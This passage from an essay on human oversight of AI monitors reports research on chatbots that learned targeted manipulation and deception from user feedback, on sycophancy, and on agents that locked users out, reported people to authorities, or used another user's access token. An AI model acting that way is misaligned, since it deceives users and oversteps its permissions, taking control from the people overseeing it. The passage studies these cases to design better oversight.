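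Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the incentive from the calculation. Designers first mark some part of the world as delicate, meaning that the AI must not use it as a means to its goal. Here that could be the driver's later preferences, $\theta$. If $s$ is a message and $s_0$ is silence, an ordinary system chooses $s$ to maximise $\mathbb{E}[R(s, \theta(s))]$, where $R$ is its reward. The path-specific version maximises

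$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s, \theta(s_0))\big],$$

which evaluates the message as if the driver's preferences had developed in silence.

For example, a flattering message might improve this week's driving by 5 units and raise the driver's later ratings of the monitor by 20, because he becomes less critical. A plain report of his lane drifts might improve his driving by 8 units without changing his preferences. A system rewarded for the sum of driving and ratings chooses flattery, which scores 25 against 8 for the plain report. If the reward excludes the gain from changing him, the system chooses the plain report, which scores 8 against 5 for flattery.

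The method removes the system's incentive to change the driver, but the plain report might still change him as a side effect. The method also requires a good estimate of how he would have developed if the system had stayed silent, which nobody can observe. And if his judgement counts as delicate, the system gets no credit for teaching him to notice his own tiredness. Designers would have to separate learning from manipulation before they write the objective.

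### Training on approval

Experiments with language models suggest that these incentives affect behaviour in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded this behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were open to manipulation, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else, so an inspector who sampled a few conversations would probably have found nothing wrong. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers, helped in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others.

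The users were simulated, and the training was more direct than most companies' methods. But in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

People's approval is a poor guide to whether an AI's influence is good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had people discuss personal conflicts with an AI. Those who talked to a flattering version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted it more and rated its answers higher. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's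 Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions, but users rated conversations with more of this risk higher.

Neither study involved people operating machines, who get firmer feedback than people discussing a quarrel because a driver's bad decision can cause a crash even if an adviser praised it. Even so, a supplier creates the same kind of incentive when it trains an AI adviser on how often clinicians accept its advice. The acceptance rate rises if the advice gets better, but also if the adviser repeats what clinicians already think or undermines their confidence in their own judgement.

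### Assistants that report or lock out their users

A general-purpose AI assistant can become a monitor without anyone planning it. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025) describes what happened when testers gave Claude Opus 4 command-line access, put it in situations where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and told it to take initiative or act boldly. The model frequently locked users out of systems it could reach, or sent mass emails to journalists and law enforcement. In one example, it found evidence that a drug company planned to falsify clinical trial results and wrote to American regulators.

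Locking the user out is on-the-loop intervention, while emailing a regulator is over-the-loop influence through a third party, like the driver's safety score. Anthropic said such action might be appropriate in principle but could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information, and it advised caution with instructions that invite bold action.

Later tests found the behaviour in other models too. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) staged a range of misconduct and found that reporting rates varied widely between model families. Telling a model to act morally raised the rate substantially, while giving it more complex tasks, or more tools and a clear workflow, lowered it. An employer could therefore change how often its assistant reports people by rewording an instruction that seems to have nothing to do with reporting.

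Anthropic's tests with *Petri* (2025), a tool that uses AI to audit other models, revealed the more basic problem of false interventions, in the sense used for the lorry. Some models tried to report companies for conduct that the test explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding more to how much a situation looked like a scandal than to whether it caused harm.

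The case for allowing assistants to report is serious. The off-switch game gives a machine reason to defer to people who share its aims, but a manager who is hiding deaths in a drug trial does not share the patients' aims and will never correct the wrong himself. Human whistleblowers have exposed many frauds but have often suffered greatly for it, and an assistant would not be risking a career.

One argument against letting an assistant report suspected fraud is that serious fraud is rare, so even a fairly accurate assistant could make mostly false accusations. Suppose 100 of a million users are committing fraud, and the assistant reports 90 per cent of them and wrongly reports one in every thousand of the rest. It would make 90 correct accusations and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one in twelve would be right. An assistant also often works from a few files without the conversations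 that would explain them, and somebody could plant false evidence for it to find. A wrongly accused person may lose a job before anyone checks, and locking users out removes the people who could have pointed out the mistake. Everyone would also have to be careful about what they write where the assistant could read it.

In their published rules, AI companies now mostly oppose assistants reporting misconduct on their own initiative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars the company's models from adopting the enforcement of laws or morality as a goal of their own, for example by whistleblowing. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct without authorisation could be right in principle, once other options have run out. But it wants Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough, mistakes could be very harmful, and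 society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still object or refuse to continue.

Rules do not guarantee that an AI system will follow them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) says the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer tasks without first asking permission. In one case it found another user's access token and used it. The model was overeager to finish its task and was not trying to police anyone, but an assistant that exceeds its permissions to finish a task could also exceed them to police people.

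For now the case against is stronger, mainly because false reports are hard to undo. An assistant does little harm by refusing to help falsify the data and explaining why, even if it has misunderstood. A company can also set up a channel in advance for the assistant to send concerns to a named compliance officer, who can look at the context. But limiting the assistant to these options protects wrongdoers who control the channel. Outside regulators could offer another channel, but they would need staff to check the reports and a way to measure how many are false.

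### Overseeing the monitor

When the operator may be the problem, somebody else has to be able to correct the monitor. Baum and Laux explain why one person struggles to do both jobs. Running a process gives people familiarity with it but can cost them the critical distance that overseeing it requires. They recommend independent overseers at other levels of the organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise divides oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. Applied to the lorry, they might look like this:

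| Who oversees | When | What they can correct | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver | During the shift | A single intervention or message | Slow changes in his own habits |
| A safety analyst | Every week or month | Thresholds, messages and the software's model | Anything the logs leave out |
| A regulator or outside auditor | At inspections and after complaints | The range of settings the firm may use | Faults that appear between inspections |

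Some corrections have to be made before the event, such as setting the threshold for emergency braking. Baum and Laux count this as oversight only if people can inspect how the system behaves in use and then revise the setting. If the manufacturer fixes the threshold and nobody can revise it, it is just part of the design. The driver could choose some settings within a range that the regulator considers safe, such as earlier or later lane corrections.

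Logs let people correct the monitor after it has acted. For each intervention, the log should record the driver's command, the command the lorry carried out, and the risk the monitor estimated. For each message, it should also record the alternatives the software compared and the objective it was maximising, because reviewers can't tell from the wording alone whether the software chose the message to make the driver feel guilty. Reviewers also need a sample of moments when the monitor did nothing, to find the hazards it missed.

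Small samples reliably catch only common faults. If an analyst checks 50 interventions at random and 10 per cent of all interventions are false, the chance of finding no false one is $0.9^{50}$, or about half a per cent. If 1 per cent are false, the chance is about 61 per cent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people also have to supervise flexible AI systems while they run, because reviewing outputs does not reliably catch errors and testing in advance can't cover every sequence of actions such a system might take. Supervision of this kind is realistic for an assistant that can pause and ask, but not for an automatic brake.

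An appeal lets the driver add information the log lacks, such as the stranded car. It should go to somebody who does not gain from the driver's low score, and who can change the threshold as well as the points. If that person can only restore points, each driver has to appeal the same problem separately. Upheld appeals are also useful data, because if ten drivers lost points at the same roadworks, the monitor probably has a fault.

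Appeals are a weak check on influence, though, because drivers complain only about interventions that still seem wrong to them. To test whether the system has changed drivers' standards, a firm could randomly choose half its drivers and stop their scores and suggestions for two months, while leaving the drowsiness alarm and emergency braking on. It would then show all the drivers the same 50 recorded interventions and ask which were justified. If the drivers who still got scores and suggestions approved of many more interventions, the system had probably changed their standards. Somebody would still have to check the recordings to find out which group judged better, because the scores and suggestions might have taught drivers to recognise real danger.

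Using a monitor can also shape how its overseers judge cases. Baum and Laux describe a doctor who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, she has learned to perceive risk partly through the system's patterns, even when she overrules it, so her corrections are no longer a fully independent check. Some reviewers should therefore be people who do not work with the monitor every day, and they should judge cases before seeing its output.

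If somebody else is put in charge, it also matters whose aims that person serves. An analyst who works for the haulage firm may correct false braking quickly, because it delays deliveries, but be slow to correct a score that keeps tired drivers on the road. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. A safety analyst who can read every log but needs the sales director's permission to change a threshold is in that position. The firm could avoid this by letting the analyst suspend any message or score immediately and requiring the director to justify switching it back on.
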